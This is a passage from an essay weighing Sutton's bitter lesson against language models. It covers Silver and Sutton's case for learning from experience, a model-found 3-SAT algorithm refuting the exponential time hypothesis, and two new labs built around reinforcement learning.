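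Sutton recommends this kind of algorithm because it turns extra computation into better performance. Kaplan's figures are therefore compatible with Sutton's argument and perhaps mildly support it. To settle the matter, a laboratory would have to publish how much of its progress came from general learning methods and how much from data that experts wrote or selected.

### Do language models follow the lesson?

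Language models are arguably the bitter lesson's greatest success. Nobody writes grammar or facts into them. They use one general architecture and one simple objective, and they improve with more computation. Sutton's own examples support this reading. He praised deep learning in speech recognition for combining little built-in knowledge with "learning on huge training sets", and those training sets were recordings of people talking.

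But Sutton also wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on most of what people have written contains many human discoveries. The 2019 essay does not settle whether learning these discoveries from text is as bad as having a programmer write them in, because at the time the two seemed like opposites.

Sutton later took a clearer position with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI needs to learn mainly from what happens when it acts. They give three main reasons:

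- **Supply.** Models have used, or will soon have used, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Experience does not run out, and it becomes more informative as the agent improves.
- **Judgement.** If people reward an answer because it looks good to them, the system can't learn a strategy that they undervalue. The alternative is a grounded reward, one that measures consequences. A person who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.
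- **Inherited mistakes.** A model trained on the best human reasoning of 1,000 years ago would have explained the physical world in religious terms. People got past such ideas by testing them.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more from its own experience working with a program that checks each step.

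Silver and Sutton acknowledge that most researchers had turned away from this approach because agents like AlphaZero succeeded in simulators with one precisely defined reward but did not carry over to open-ended problems in the real world. Human data offered a much wider range of abilities. But Silver and Sutton think that in relying on it, the field gave up something valuable, the agent's ability to discover its own knowledge.

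They also propose a way to define rewards outside games. A user would state a goal such as getting fitter, and a network would combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the combination according to the user's satisfaction. They report no experiment testing this. The success of DeepMind's game programs offers little support for the proposal, because those programs never had to work out what counted as winning. They also acknowledge that learning from physical events will be slow, since a system would have to wait for the result of a drug trial, for example.

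### A discovery by a model that learned from text

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, so doubling the computation allows only one more variable. Under the exponential time hypothesis, which two researchers proposed in 1999, no algorithm could avoid exponential growth, because for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps.

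The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so no such c exists. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens. OpenAI's AI independently found a refutation, and both companies have computer-checked proofs. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other results about which problems are hard, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

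Silver and Sutton wrote that new theorems lie beyond human understanding and that "existing human data" cannot capture them. A system that starts from human data has now refuted a hypothesis that human experts had built on for more than 25 years. Hexagon, the website where Anthropic posted the paper, labels it as only partly understood by people. Starting from human text evidently doesn't prevent a system from going beyond what humans know, at least in mathematics.

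This doesn't show that imitation alone was enough. Claude models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and in its account of how the proof came about, Anthropic does not explain how it trained this one. Silver and Sutton can reasonably argue that practice with checkable answers took the model past its human sources, but defenders of pretraining can reply that such practice would have achieved nothing without a good starting point.

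The starting point matters because a system that almost never succeeds has almost no rewards to learn from. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row. A system that picks the right step one time in ten will complete the proof about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, which is practically never. If reading human proofs raises that chance to 90%, the system will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. DeepMind had the same problem with StarCraft, and AlphaStar needed human games to get started.

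The best reply from the other side is the history of Go. AlphaGo also began with human games, and AlphaGo Zero showed within two years that they were unnecessary, though people could have argued otherwise in 2016. A proof checker, like the rules of Go, gives a fast and indisputable verdict, so a system might learn mathematics from scratch by starting with very easy theorems. Such a system would still lack the earlier human work that Claude learned from by reading. The 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works, and the hypothesis it refutes was a human idea about which question was worth asking.

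Part of the disagreement is about aims. Physics World quotes Silver as saying that supplying human knowledge doesn't answer the deepest question in AI, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". A language model that learns to prove theorems from human text and practice leaves that question open, however useful it is. For someone who wants the theorems, it is enough that the combination works.

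### Two companies that bet on experience

Silver and Sutton have each left their previous employer to pursue learning from experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, launched in London in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in Europe so far. The company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Junhyuk Oh, the first author of the DiscoRL paper, leads that work.

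Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton considers current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab's goal is an agent that keeps learning as it acts and runs on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the brain when he criticised Sutton's essay. This goal is consistent with the essay, since a method that learns more per watt would also do more with a large computer. But it shows that Sutton doesn't expect today's methods to succeed just by growing.

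The founders explain their reasons in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Most of them stop learning when their training ends, and further training can make a network lose what it knew before. Sutton believes this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, can be solved. He and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". Under their "big world hypothesis", the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant correction.

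If that hypothesis is right, DeepMind's board-game results are poor evidence for Oak Lab's approach. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of its world, and it could stop learning once it played well because the rules of chess would not change. Elsayed and colleagues' streaming agents are closer to that approach, but a conventional agent with a large memory still scored higher on most of the control tasks.
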